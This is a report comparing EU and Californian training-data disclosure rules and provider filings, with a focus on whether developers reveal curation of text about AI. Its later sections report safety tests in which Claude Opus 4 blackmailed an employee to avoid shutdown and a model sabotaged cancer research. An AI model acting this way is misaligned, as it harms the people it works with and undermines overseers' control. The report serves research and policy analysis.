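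A company that argued its stories were not synthetic data would still have to cover them in the rest of the documentation, including item 2. It might do better to accept that item 12 applies and argue that the specific permission to leave out the purpose of synthetic data overrides the general duty to explain what the datasets are for. If that argument succeeded, a developer would have to give a purpose for deleting hostile stories about AI but not for writing friendly ones, although the friendly ones had the larger effect in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

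### The stronger bill of April 2024

Irwin wanted to help people judge the AI products they use. In her statement to the Assembly committee, she called the selection of training data the foundation for consumer confidence. She was also concerned about bias, and in KQED's *The Legislature's Top Expert on Tech is Taking on the Industry*, she compared undisclosed training data to a drug trial that enrolled only white suburban men. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) also cites hallucinations, privacy and copyright as reasons for transparency. The committees did not consider how training text portrays AI, but a slanted selection of text about AI is similar to the problem Irwin described.

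Her original bill, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024), required developers to describe each dataset under five headings and make a disclosure about synthetic data. It did not require them to describe how they cleaned or modified the data. Amendments on 22 April 2024 made the bill far more demanding, but later amendments removed much of the added text.

| Subject | Bill as amended on 22 April 2024 | Law as enacted |
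|---|---|---|
| Unit of description | Each dataset | A high-level summary of the datasets |
| Amount | Number of data points in each dataset | Number of data points, in general ranges if the developer prefers |
| Kind of data | Definition of each category, with the format and sample values | Types of data points |
| Cleaning and modification | A description, with the purpose | Whether there was any, with the purpose |
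| Merged datasets | The same disclosures for the original datasets | No separate duty |
| Dates of use | First and last | First |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used it; purpose optional | Same |

The April version would have made it hard to hide a collection of stories about well-behaved AI. Even if the developer had merged the collection into a larger corpus, it would have had to describe it separately, including its size, purpose and sample values, which for text might have meant extracts. The dates of first and last use would have shown whether the collection was used only in a short period at the end of training. These disclosures could have revealed all five facts about added text, but what they revealed about removed text would have depended on how much detail counted as "a description".

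The Assembly committee proposed requiring only a high-level summary at its hearing on 30 April. Its staff reasoned that each answer might be harmless alone, but competitors could combine them to infer exactly what data a developer had used. They also thought that developers of existing systems might have no record of when they first and last used each dataset. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the choice of datasets was itself proprietary. By the Senate hearing in June, the bill had dropped the duty on merged datasets and allowed developers to give numbers in ranges.

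The amendments of 19 August then cut the sample values and replaced the description of cleaning with a statement of "whether there was any" cleaning. The Senate's floor analysis, also in the record that CalMatters published, describes the amendments as relaxing the documentation requirements. The list of organisations opposed to the bill shrank from eleven in June to three in August. The looser requirements may have reduced the opposition, but the August version also covered only generative AI, which probably mattered more to the insurers and bankers on the earlier list.

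### How much must a developer say about its purposes?

The final law keeps a shorter version of item 9. Developers must state whether there was any "cleaning, processing, or other modification to the datasets", including "the intended purpose of those efforts". The grammar is awkward because the Senate changed only the opening words of the sentence.

On a narrow reading of AB 2013, developers can explain their data cleaning in one sentence: "We cleaned and filtered our data to improve its quality." On a broad reading, they must name each distinct purpose. If a company removed duplicates to save computing time, spam to improve its model's writing, and hostile stories about AI to improve its model's conduct, it would have to state all three aims.

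The August amendment favours the narrow reading, since the Senate removed the duty to describe modifications. Item 9 also refers to a single "purpose", although statutes often use a singular noun to cover several things. But the Senate kept the words about purpose. Item 12 also expressly makes it optional to state the purpose of synthetic data, while item 9 doesn't make it optional to state the purpose of modifications. A developer that says it modified its data but doesn't say why has therefore left out something the law requires.

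All twelve items are part of a "high-level summary", which suggests that they can be brief. But the Assembly committee added those words to stop competitors from reconstructing a training set, and a statement of aims reveals little about particular datasets. A high-level summary can omit keywords, thresholds and the names of classifiers. It can also group similar aims, as a company with forty filters would have to do. But if the company removed text partly to change how its model speaks about AI, a summary that mentions only quality is inaccurate, however general it is.

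The phrase "including, but not limited to" appears twice, once before the summary and once before the twelve items. It makes the list a minimum, so a developer cannot treat an important fact as irrelevant just because it isn't listed. But the phrase doesn't specify what else to include or how fully to answer a listed item, so it only weakly supports the broad reading. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained during the debate that similar wording left companies unsure what lawmakers expected.

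A later law changed the wording of this phrase but not its meaning. The opening paragraph of the 2024 act said "including, but not be limited to", as shown in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), from an archive of AI legislation. AB 1170, California's annual bill for tidying up its codes, removed only the word "be", according to AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1170 (Dixon)* (2025) says that such a bill may contain only nonsubstantive changes.

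The most defensible reading, which falls between these two, is that developers don't have to explain how they altered their data but must honestly state, in general terms, their main purposes for altering it. Crowell & Moring advises companies to document the processing methods for each dataset. Those records would let a company disclose what either reading requires.

Even on the broad reading, item 9 covers only the purpose of a change, not its target. The imaginary provider from the European example, which removed 15 billion tokens of text hostile to AI, could comply by writing that it had filtered its data "for quality and to make the model safer", if those were its aims. A provider that had removed instructions for making explosives could write the same sentence. Readers would learn that the provider had filtered its data, but not that it had targeted text about AI.

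Item 9 would reveal more if the motive were commercial. If the provider had removed the text so that its assistant would criticise AI companies less often, an honest statement of purpose would disclose which behaviour the provider wanted to change and in which direction. But a provider with this motive would also have the strongest reason to give its purpose as "quality" instead.

### Is leaving text out a "modification"?

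Item 9 applies only if the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified "the datasets", and the law doesn't define any of these words. A developer that downloads a public collection and deletes the pages hostile to AI has processed it in the ordinary sense of the word, and cleaning data usually involves deleting some of it. AB 2013 also has nothing like the European instruction that excludes "data selection practices" from the section on removed content. Item 9 should therefore cover filtering an existing collection.

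Item 9 would cover very little of what people normally call cleaning if "the datasets" meant only the ones a developer finally trained on, because no deletion before training would count. A developer could argue for that reading and say it never altered those datasets.

The argument for disclosure is weaker if the developer never had the text. A company might program its crawler to skip a forum about the dangers of AI, or license one news archive and turn down a more critical one. In both cases it chooses its data without modifying a dataset. No item in AB 2013 requires it to list the sources it rejected, even though Irwin had said that building consumer confidence starts with the selection of training data.

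Upsampling is harder to classify. A developer that wants to train its model on a set of favourable essays five times could build a new file containing five copies of each essay, which would modify the dataset. It could instead leave the original file alone, set the training software to draw from it five times as often, and argue that the dataset is unchanged. The model would learn from the same text either way. "Processing" may be broad enough to cover the software setting, but a developer could reasonably take the word to mean work on the data itself.

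Rewriting existing text is the clearest case. Putting a friendly robot into *Huckleberry Finn* modifies the text, so the developer would have to state its purpose for the change under item 9. If the developer used a model to do the rewriting, item 12 would probably apply too. A separate collection of new stories, however, doesn't modify any existing text. The developer might have to report a modification if it merged the stories into an older dataset, but it could avoid this by keeping them in their own file.

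### The two laws compared

The table shows what each law requires for the five facts, assuming that the developer answers honestly but volunteers nothing.

| Fact | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection happened | Partly: general approach to selecting from large public datasets; whether the provider generated synthetic data | Mostly: whether the developer modified its datasets or used synthetic data; rejected sources and some upsampling may escape |
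| Text about AI was the target | No, unless it was a main criterion for selecting from a large public dataset | No, unless the stated purpose or a type of label reveals it |
| Direction | No, with the same possible exception | No, unless the stated purpose reveals it |
| Amount | No: only a size band for the whole corpus | No: only the number of data points, in general ranges |
| Model and training stage | Model by version name; all stages together | System or service; no stage, only dates of first use |

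## What have developers actually published?

Developers have volunteered little beyond what the two laws require, and in some fields they have given less than required. Eleven European summaries from seven providers don't mention text about AI systems. This omission doesn't show whether the providers curated such text, because the form has no question about it.

### OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

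OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the EU on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a seven-page form dated the previous day, describes the training text as a multilingual mixture of public data, data from partnerships, synthetic data and human-generated text, "curated and filtered for quality and safety". OpenAI gives the size of the training text as more than 10 trillion tokens.

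This shows that OpenAI selected its text, which is the first of the five facts, but not what criteria it used. Filtering for safety could mean removing racist abuse, bomb-making instructions, or stories in which an AI system deceives its makers.

The company names only one dataset, Common Crawl. It doesn't identify the snapshots it used or describe its general approach to selecting pages from them, although the template requires that description. It mentions quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering only in the next field, which covers smaller public datasets.

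Elsewhere in the form, OpenAI does say what some of its filters target. It filters out personal information and uses the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets when deciding which websites to exclude. It screens for illegal content with keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which recognises known files by a digital fingerprint. Each description is a sentence or two long and reveals no thresholds or keywords. OpenAI could describe any filter on text about AI in the same way.

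OpenAI says it generates synthetic data with three of its released models, GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. It says it also uses specialised internal and third-party models for "targeted training objectives", such as adding data where specialised material is scarce. These models may write examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding, multimodal understanding, safety and evaluation. The template doesn't require providers to give purposes, so OpenAI disclosed more than it had to.

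Stories about well-behaved AI could fit under "safety" and might also count as scarce material, but so could sample conversations in which an assistant refuses to help with a crime. OpenAI wrote "N/A" in seven of the ten optional boxes in its form, including those on synthetic data and other data processing, where it could have distinguished between the two kinds of text.

### The same words for different models

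OpenAI also published summaries for two older models in late July 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) match the GPT-6 Astra summary word for word on filtering and the purposes of synthetic data, apart from the model's name. The summaries differ in the dates, the amount of video and the models that generated synthetic data.

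GPT-6 Astra came out almost nine months after GPT-5.2. OpenAI could have started or stopped adding favourable stories about AI in between, and the same sentences would have been accurate for both models. OpenAI also applies each summary to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so the form for GPT-6 Astra covers versions OpenAI hasn't released yet. If one of those versions received a final burst of training on synthetic documents, as in Tice and colleagues' experiment, readers would learn of it only if OpenAI updated the form.

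Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family also covers seven other models, from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its summary of the same title for the Gemma 4 family (2026) describes the data in almost the same words. If Google had curated text about AI for some models in a family but not others, readers could not tell which.

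Google is unusual in describing pretraining and post-training data separately. It lists web documents, code, images, audio and video for pretraining, and instruction examples, reinforcement-learning data and human preferences for post-training. But it doesn't say at which stage it uses its filters or synthetic data.

Even a summary for a single model can cover more than one state of its training. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark lists June 2026 as the latest date data was collected, although Meta released the model in April. Meta presumably trained it further after release, but readers can't tell what the newer data contained.

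### How other providers describe selection

Google gives more detail than OpenAI about removing legal content. In the field on copyright opt-outs, it reports filtering for quality and safety, and says the process "may also involve filtering irrelevant or harmful content". Its examples are pornography, violent content and child sexual abuse material. A script in which robots wage war on humanity is violent, and a company could regard an essay on how AI systems might deceive their overseers as harmful. Google doesn't indicate whether it had either in mind, and because it says "may", it is unclear whether it applied these filters at all.

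Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for Ministral 3 3B, a small model, states that Mistral curated and optimised the data to improve the model's "multimodal, multilingual, and text-generation capabilities". Mistral also uses "proprietary filters" and safety classifiers to remove illegal content. None of this suggests that Mistral selected text for its portrayal of AI, but the stated purpose is too general to rule this out.

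Meta lists "cleaning, filtering, summarization and ratings" in the section on illegal content. Summarising is a form of rewriting, so Meta may have changed the content of some documents. It doesn't explain what it summarised or what the ratings measured. They could have measured a page's grammar, accuracy or attitude to AI.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the narrowest account of data selection. The company reports "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking", but only as measures against illegal content. It omits the field for other relevant characteristics of the data and every optional box except the last, which it marks "Not applicable".

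xAI published two versions of its summary for Grok 4.5. In xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), from July, the company says that it curated and filtered the data for quality and safety, the phrase OpenAI also uses. The August version, SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which the company issued under its new name, keeps the phrase and covers Grok 4.6 as well. It also identifies some data by stage: Grok 4.6 received additional post-training that included anonymised records of work in Cursor, a coding tool. A provider can therefore link a kind of data to a model and a training stage in one sentence.

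All six commercial providers say they selected data in some way, but none gives a criterion that would distinguish pages about AI from other pages.

### What they disclose about synthetic text

Each of the six also reports using synthetic data, but their answers otherwise vary a great deal. Mistral AI names two of its released models as generators and says it also obtained synthetic datasets from other companies. Google names the Gemini 3 family and writes that it "may" also use internal models. The form requires developers to name any generators that are on the market, but Anthropic lists only types of model, such as large language models, and gives no purpose for the data.

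Meta describes some of its synthetic data as "ideal responses", presumably sample answers for an assistant to imitate, which developers commonly use in post-training. These show an AI system behaving as the company wants, so they are similar to the synthetic documents in the experiments. But those documents describe AI systems from the outside instead of answering a user, and Meta doesn't mention any synthetic text of that kind.

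xAI's answer changed between its two versions. In July, xAI wrote only that a combination of internal models generated data for "targeted training objectives". In August, SpacexAI replaced this with almost the same two sentences that OpenAI had used at the end of July, including the same six purposes in the same order. The two companies may generate similar data, or one may have borrowed the other's wording, or both may have relied on an earlier document. If companies share standard wording, their mention of "safety" is weak evidence about what either of them did.

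### The missing domain names

The form requires a list of the most important domains a provider crawled, but the providers published categories of website instead. In July 2025, the law firm Pinsent Masons wrote that developers would have to publish such a list. The European Commission also told rightsholders to expect detailed information about scraped data.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists academic, research and patent repositories, legal and government resources, document-sharing services, community sites and regional portals. Google lists educational, government, legal and research websites. Anthropic lists technical documentation, open-source software, reference sites, document-sharing sites and mathematics sites, and says the data includes top-level domains "such as .com, .org, and .net". Meta refers readers to a web page about its crawlers. Mistral AI also gives categories, but writes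 "NA" where it should name its crawler, so website owners don't know which crawler to block.

On 7 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Five days later, SpacexAI named one site, its own social network X, as an example of the sharing services that its largest domains "may" include, but it still published no list.

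A domain list would at least let researchers check whether it included well-known sources of criticism of AI. Categories are too broad for that check, since a "community site" could be a forum about the dangers of AI or one about gardening.

OpenAI says its crawl ran from about 2018 to August 2025 for GPT-5.2, but from about March 2013 to May 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. The new starting date is more than two years before the company was founded. OpenAI may be counting pages that others collected, but it doesn't explain the change.

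### A developer that links to its data

The Swiss National AI Institute, which develops the Apertus family of open models, publishes much more about its training data. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives the size of the text as 17 trillion tokens. The summary describes and links to six large text datasets, refers readers to a full list of the pretraining datasets, and links to code for preparing the data.

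The institute describes its filters more precisely than the commercial providers do. It removed toxic documents with a classifier trained on a public collection of examples, and it also used quality classifiers, which it makes available. It applied website owners' opt-outs to crawls dating back to 2013.

Yet the form itself has large gaps. The institute ticked "yes" for synthetic data but did not give its modality, the model that generated it or its purpose. It also ticked "yes" for crawlers but gave no other details about them. On its own, the form provides less information about synthetic data than OpenAI's does.

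The links make up for much of this. A researcher could download one of the source datasets, count the documents that mention AI, apply the published filters and count again. They could also run the toxicity classifier on a sample of writing about AI to see whether it removes text about hostile robots more often than text about helpful ones. These tests could establish the target, direction and amount of the institute's removals, even if the effect on writing about AI was accidental.

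Finding added text would take more work. The summary shows where to look, but someone would have to search the datasets for synthetic stories about AI. When the institute completed the form, it had not yet released the final code for preparing Apertus 1.5's text, only the code for the first version.

### Late summaries for older models

The template's introduction, which the Swiss institute left in its form, tells providers to complete the summary before they release a model in the EU. The table compares the release dates with the dates on the summaries.

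| Model | Release in the EU | Date on the summary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 2 July 2026 | At least 7 months late |
| Ministral 3 3B | 2 December 2025 | 31 July 2025 | 4 months early |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 30 July 2026 | 231 days late |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 8 July 2026 (version 2) | Unclear for version 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 29 July 2026 | 97 days late |
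| Gemma 4 | April 2026 | 31 July 2026 | At least 3 months late |
| Muse Image | 7 July 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 1 day early |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 6 days early |
| Apertus 1.5 | 14 July 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 3 days late |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | Same day |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | Same day |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 1 day early |

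Google's and OpenAI's summaries for older models are dated July 2026, shortly before the AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August. Most newer models had a summary by the day of release. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Image, for example, is dated the day before the model's release. The prospect of enforcement probably led providers to publish sooner, but it did not lead them to list domains.

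The dates on the forms do not always show when they were published. Mistral's form is dated four months before the model's release, but when Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries in January 2026, they found none from Mistral, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI. Either Mistral published the form later, or it was too hard to find. Meta writes "7/8/26", which could mean 8 July or 7 August, but AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) records it as 8 July and gives 21 July as the date the Lab evaluated the document.

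### How researchers grade the summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues developed 242 measures for grading summaries. They score each summary separately for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find, use and understand the document). Two of the three researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab, which now uses their method in a public tracker.

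For each measure, an evaluator gives 1 for a sufficient answer, 0.5 for a partly sufficient one and 0 for an insufficient one. The researchers then weight the measures by importance and average the results, first within each section of the form and then across sections. They convert the resulting percentages into grades from A+ to F. The score includes optional boxes, so providers gain by filling them in, and excludes questions that don't apply.

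In January 2026, the researchers found five documents to assess. The summary for Apertus scored highest, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. Summaries for three other models, from Hugging Face, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI, scored more than 80% for transparency. Microsoft's data card for Phi-4 scored 33.3% for transparency and 24.5% for usefulness, though the company had not labelled it as a public summary.

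By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and considered another 20 missing. The large commercial providers had started to publish, and the typical grade had fallen to a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. A later version of the Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, includes GPT-6 Astra. It lists 80 summaries, of which the Lab had graded 64, and another 46 as missing. OpenAI's language models all have a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. In the same order, Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark each have a C and a D+, Grok 4.5 and Ministral 3 3B each have two Cs, Gemini 3 Pro has a C+ and a C, and Apertus 1.5 has a B+ and an A+.

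The number of missing summaries depends partly on how one reads the rules. The tracker lists Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as missing a summary, but Google names that model in its form for the Gemini 3 Pro family. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Accountability Lab accepts that OpenAI might not need a separate summary for Sol if Sol is based on Luna, but plans to treat such models separately because of their capabilities. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary.

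The scores also involve judgement. Blankvoort and colleagues chose the weights themselves and had not yet tested the method with providers, regulators or rightsholders. In their first assessment, one researcher scored each document and another checked the result. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than two researchers independently reaching the same scores.

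The main limitation of these measures is that they assess only the information the template requests. A provider can score highly by answering the form well without disclosing how it selected text about AI. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic 90% for transparency on data processing, although Anthropic describes its filtering there only as "filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Anthropic's document as a whole scores 56.5% for transparency and 48.9% for usefulness, largely because it gives few details about data sources.

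The AI Accountability Lab's *Ministral 3 3B* gives Mistral scores of 57.9% and 58.9%, deducting points for omitting crawled domains and a full list of large datasets. The Lab also criticises providers for naming Common Crawl without giving the version. With the version, researchers could download the same snapshots and measure how AI appears in them before filtering, although they still couldn't see what the provider removed.

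### The Californian statements

OpenAI's documentation under AB 2013, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, is about a page long and covers all the company's systems together. For item 9, on modifications to the datasets and their purpose, OpenAI writes one sentence, saying that it uses "a variety of techniques" to process the data "to improve the performance and accuracy of our models".

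OpenAI gives different purposes in its European summaries than in its Californian statement. In the summaries, it says it filters text for quality and safety. "Performance" in the Californian statement may be broad enough to include safety, but someone who read only that statement would not learn that safety was one of OpenAI's purposes. If OpenAI changed its training text to influence how its models behave, the European summaries give a slightly better hint of it, even though only California's law requires developers to state a purpose.

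The rest of the statement is equally general. OpenAI says the data helps its systems "better understand human language and the world" and contains "trillions of tokens". The company confirms that it uses synthetic data but doesn't say why, which the law allows. It names no model, so readers can't connect the answers to a particular system.

According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), Anthropic uses a different layout, numbering its answers and adding context to each, but neither company identifies specific datasets. Goodwin expects many other developers to base their documents on these early examples.

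Tyler Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that a chatbot appears to have written Anthropic's document, and that Anthropic and its peers are not taking the law seriously. He points to stylistic habits such as frequent headings and bullet points with bold labels. Style alone can't prove who wrote a text, and a machine-written answer could still be accurate. Longer answers are not necessarily more specific, which matters more to readers than who wrote them.

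### The providers' case

Providers can defend short answers by pointing out that both laws require only a summary. PYMNTS notes that the Californian law doesn't define how detailed the summary must be. Even the European field for domain names is headed "Summary of the most relevant domain names crawled", so a provider could argue that a list of categories summarizes the names.

Maynard, who has compiled the published summaries into a dataset, also considers the template deliberately modest (*What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*). On this view, the Commission is to blame if the answers disappoint researchers.

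The other main argument against disclosure is that it would reveal trade secrets. Many developers start with Common Crawl, so much of the difference between their datasets comes from what they filter out, repeat and add. A competitor that knew a company's filters and most productive websites could copy years of work. Providers could add that the Swiss institute has less to lose from openness because it builds its models from public datasets. xAI sought a preliminary injunction in its court challenge to AB 2013, according to AI-Radar's *California vs. xAI*.

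Developers have a strong case for keeping the details of their filters secret, which the Commission's Notice expressly protects, but a much weaker case for withholding domain names. The Commission had already weighed confidentiality when it limited the list to the top 10% of domains, and the instructions are to list domains rather than categories. A list might help website owners sue, as Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, but helping people enforce their rights is one of the summary's purposes.

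Open Future (2024), which campaigned for a detailed template, argued that trade secrets should not serve as a "blanket justification" for withholding information that people have legitimate reasons to want. The published summaries support a narrower version of this argument. OpenAI names the piracy list it uses, and Google gives pornography and violence as examples of what it may remove, so both companies evidently think they can say what a filter targets without revealing how it works.

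Trade secrecy is therefore a poor explanation for why the documents never mention text about AI. The providers may not curate such text, or they may curate it but have seen no field that requires them to report it. The table shows what the documents establish about each of the five facts.

| Document | Selection happened | Text about AI was the target | Direction | Amount | Model and training stage |
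|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra | Yes: filters for quality and safety; synthetic data | No | No | No | Model and its later releases; no stage |
| Google: Gemini 3 Pro, Gemma 4 | Yes: filters for quality and safety; synthetic data | No | No | No | Family of models; no stage for filters or synthetic data |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 5 | Partly: filters for illegal content; synthetic data | No | No | No | Model; no stage |
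| Mistral: Ministral 3 3B | Yes: curation to improve capabilities; synthetic data | No | No | No | Three versions together; no stage |
| Meta: Muse Spark | Yes: filtering, summarisation and ratings; synthetic data | No | No | No | Model; no stage |
| xAI: Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | Yes: filters for quality and safety; synthetic data | No | No | No | Models; stage only for some of Grok 4.6's data |
| Swiss institute: Apertus 1.5 | Yes: published filters; synthetic data | Not stated; researchers could test the filters | Not stated; researchers could test the filters | Not stated; researchers could measure removals | Four versions together; separate pretraining and post-training code |
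| OpenAI: Californian statement | Yes: processing for performance and accuracy; synthetic data | No | No | No | All systems together; no stage |

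## Do the filings show curation that developers have described elsewhere?

Anthropic has described publicly how it trains Claude models on machine-written documents and stories about well-behaved AI. Its European summary for Claude Opus 5 mentions no such text. OpenAI has described similar training, but only for research models, which don't need a filing. Two cases are a small basis for general conclusions, but Anthropic's account is detailed enough to compare with the five facts one by one.

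### How Anthropic writes text about AI

Anthropic's constitution is a public document that sets out how the company wants Claude to think and behave. According to *Claude's new constitution*, the company's announcement of it, Claude uses the document to write synthetic training data, including data that helps the model learn and understand the constitution. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's methods in much more detail and includes several of the prompts.

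The work followed a poor result on a safety test. In the test, an AI system with access to a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the same account. Kutasov and colleagues think the model took the test for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. It had probably learned those expectations from science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

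The remedy they describe adds text about AI rather than removing the science fiction. Claude first proposes about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, then divides them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. Claude writes several documents for each subtype while referring to the constitution. A fresh copy of the model then rewrites each draft to fit the constitution better. Anthropic scores the results for consistency with the constitution and filters out those that score too low.

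The instructions call for a range of tones, so some documents may criticise the constitution. But any quotes from Claude must agree with the constitution, and Kutasov and colleagues wanted no examples of models acting against it. The documents are therefore selected more for how AI behaves in them than for whether the writer approves of AI. Because the constitution is public, readers can work out in some detail what kind of behaviour the documents promote.

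The team made the first stories by giving a base model (one without chat training) the constitution and asking for fiction about a superintelligent AI that embodies it. A later set of about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, shows characters with good "mental health", who set boundaries and handle self-criticism well. Many are about ordinary difficult conversations, and they don't target the situations in the tests.

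In the experiments, training on more than 300 million tokens of documents, including some stories, cut the rate of blackmail from over 60% to 25%. Training on a collection with more emphasis on positive stories cut it from 65% to 19%. The advantage lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Anthropic ran these tests itself, mostly on small and mid-sized models, and doesn't know what makes the stories work. Kutasov and colleagues say any stories about a kind and ethical AI might be enough.

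Kutasov and colleagues also say that Anthropic applied these techniques to "every production model beginning with Opus 4.5". This confirms that Anthropic curated portrayals of AI in the training data for models the public can use, although they don't specify which techniques each model received. Their token counts all come from experiments, and they give no amounts for released models.

They are also unclear about the training stage. In the experiments, the documents came after pretraining and before chat examples and reinforcement learning, roughly where other developers put midtraining. But one of the prompts for rewriting the documents includes the statement that Anthropic will use them "in pre-training". For the released models, readers can be confident only that the documents came before reinforcement learning.

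### What the filings contain

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, when the European duty already applied to new models. The AI Accountability Lab could not find a public summary for it, according to the lab's evaluation page, *Claude Opus 4.5*. The lab also lists the summaries for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as missing. There is therefore no known European filing to compare with what Kutasov and colleagues say about Opus 4.5, the first model they name.

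The Lab did find summaries for Opus 4.7 and later models. The one for Opus 5 dates from July 2026, more than two months after Kutasov and colleagues published their account, so their account can't confirm what Anthropic did for that model. Anthropic probably used the same methods, since they had been part of its production training for about six months and the team expected them to keep working for future models. The comparison depends on this inference.

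Anthropic lists "synthetic text" in the field on types of text, alongside software code, mathematical data, prose in various languages, and prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning. It confirms in the section on synthetic data that it used synthetic text and images, some from Anthropic models that are not on the market. Documents about the constitution would fit these entries. The table compares the form with the research account.

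| Fact | Kutasov and colleagues, on released models | EU summary for Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection happened | Yes: Anthropic generates, rewrites and scores documents | Partly: synthetic data; filters for illegal content |
| Text about AI was the target | Yes | No |
| Direction | Yes: towards AI that follows the constitution | No |
| Amount | No: token counts for experiments only | No: more than 10 trillion tokens of text overall |
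| Model and training stage | Partly: production models from Opus 4.5; before reinforcement learning | Model only |

Even the research account doesn't fully pass the five-fact test, because it leaves out the amount used for released models. That figure couldn't be found on the form either. The largest collection in the experiments, about 350 million tokens, would be less than 0.004% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. Anthropic could use a hundred times as much without changing the size box it ticked.

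If Anthropic did use such documents for Opus 5, then a provider can deliberately curate text about AI, describe the practice publicly, and still file a summary with no sign of it. A similar omission in another provider's summary is therefore weak evidence that the provider doesn't do the same.

The missing passage doesn't show that Anthropic tried to hide the practice, since it had already published its methods and some of its prompts. It also doesn't show that Anthropic broke the law, because the template doesn't require developers to state the subject or purpose of synthetic text. Even if Anthropic had named the models that generated its synthetic text, readers wouldn't know what Anthropic had them write.

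### California and the system cards

AB 2013 covers systems released since 2022, so Anthropic's Californian documentation should cover Opus 4.5, for which the AI Accountability Lab found no European summary. Johnston reports that the document lists four types of data: text, images, human preference data, and "safety and adversarial data". Anthropic's documents about the constitution could fall under text or under "safety and adversarial data". But the latter label could equally refer to harmful requests that Claude should refuse, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic curated text about AI, or whether any such curation added or removed text.

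The Californian document is no more informative about amounts. Johnston quotes Anthropic as describing datasets of "billions of tokens", which he considers a large underestimate. The company's European form for Opus 5 supports his view, as it lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text alone. The two documents may cover different models, but the gap is so large that the Californian figure is almost useless for judging how much of any kind of text Anthropic added.

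The European form for Opus 5 links to Anthropic's page of system cards, which are long reports on each model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on training data and process, which mentions "data generated internally at Anthropic" and filtering methods such as deduplication and classification. The section doesn't mention documents about the constitution or stories about AI.

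The equivalent section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published after the research account, comes slightly closer to describing this curation. Anthropic says that it used synthetic data from other models and that post-training aimed to align the assistant's behaviour with the constitution. A reader of that section would learn which document guided Claude's training, but not that the model had probably been trained on invented blog posts, podcasts and fiction based on it.

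A constitution describes the behaviour a company wants, while the five facts concern the text it used to produce that behaviour. Anthropic says it publishes the constitution partly so that people can tell intended behaviour from unintended. That helps users, but a researcher who wants to know whether Claude's good conduct comes from stories, worked examples or reinforcement learning also needs to know about the training text.

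### OpenAI's study of research models

OpenAI's March 2026 study of alignment midtraining concerns research models. It used synthetic documents from Tice and colleagues. In three training runs, OpenAI imitated its production process for models like o4-mini. One run included 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another included the same number about badly behaved AI, and the third included neither. OpenAI mixed in no other data at that stage.

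OpenAI gave none of the three models safety training, which made the effect of the documents easier to isolate but also made the models unlike a finished product. The three scored about equally on science and competitive programming tests, so differences in general ability are unlikely to explain the results.

The effect mostly faded on tests less like the documents, with two exceptions among the chat tests. On a blackmail scenario, the model trained on favourable documents behaved better than the one trained on unfavourable documents. On a benchmark that measures concern for human well-being in difficult trade-offs, the model trained on unfavourable documents did better. On both tests, both models did substantially better than the one trained without the documents.

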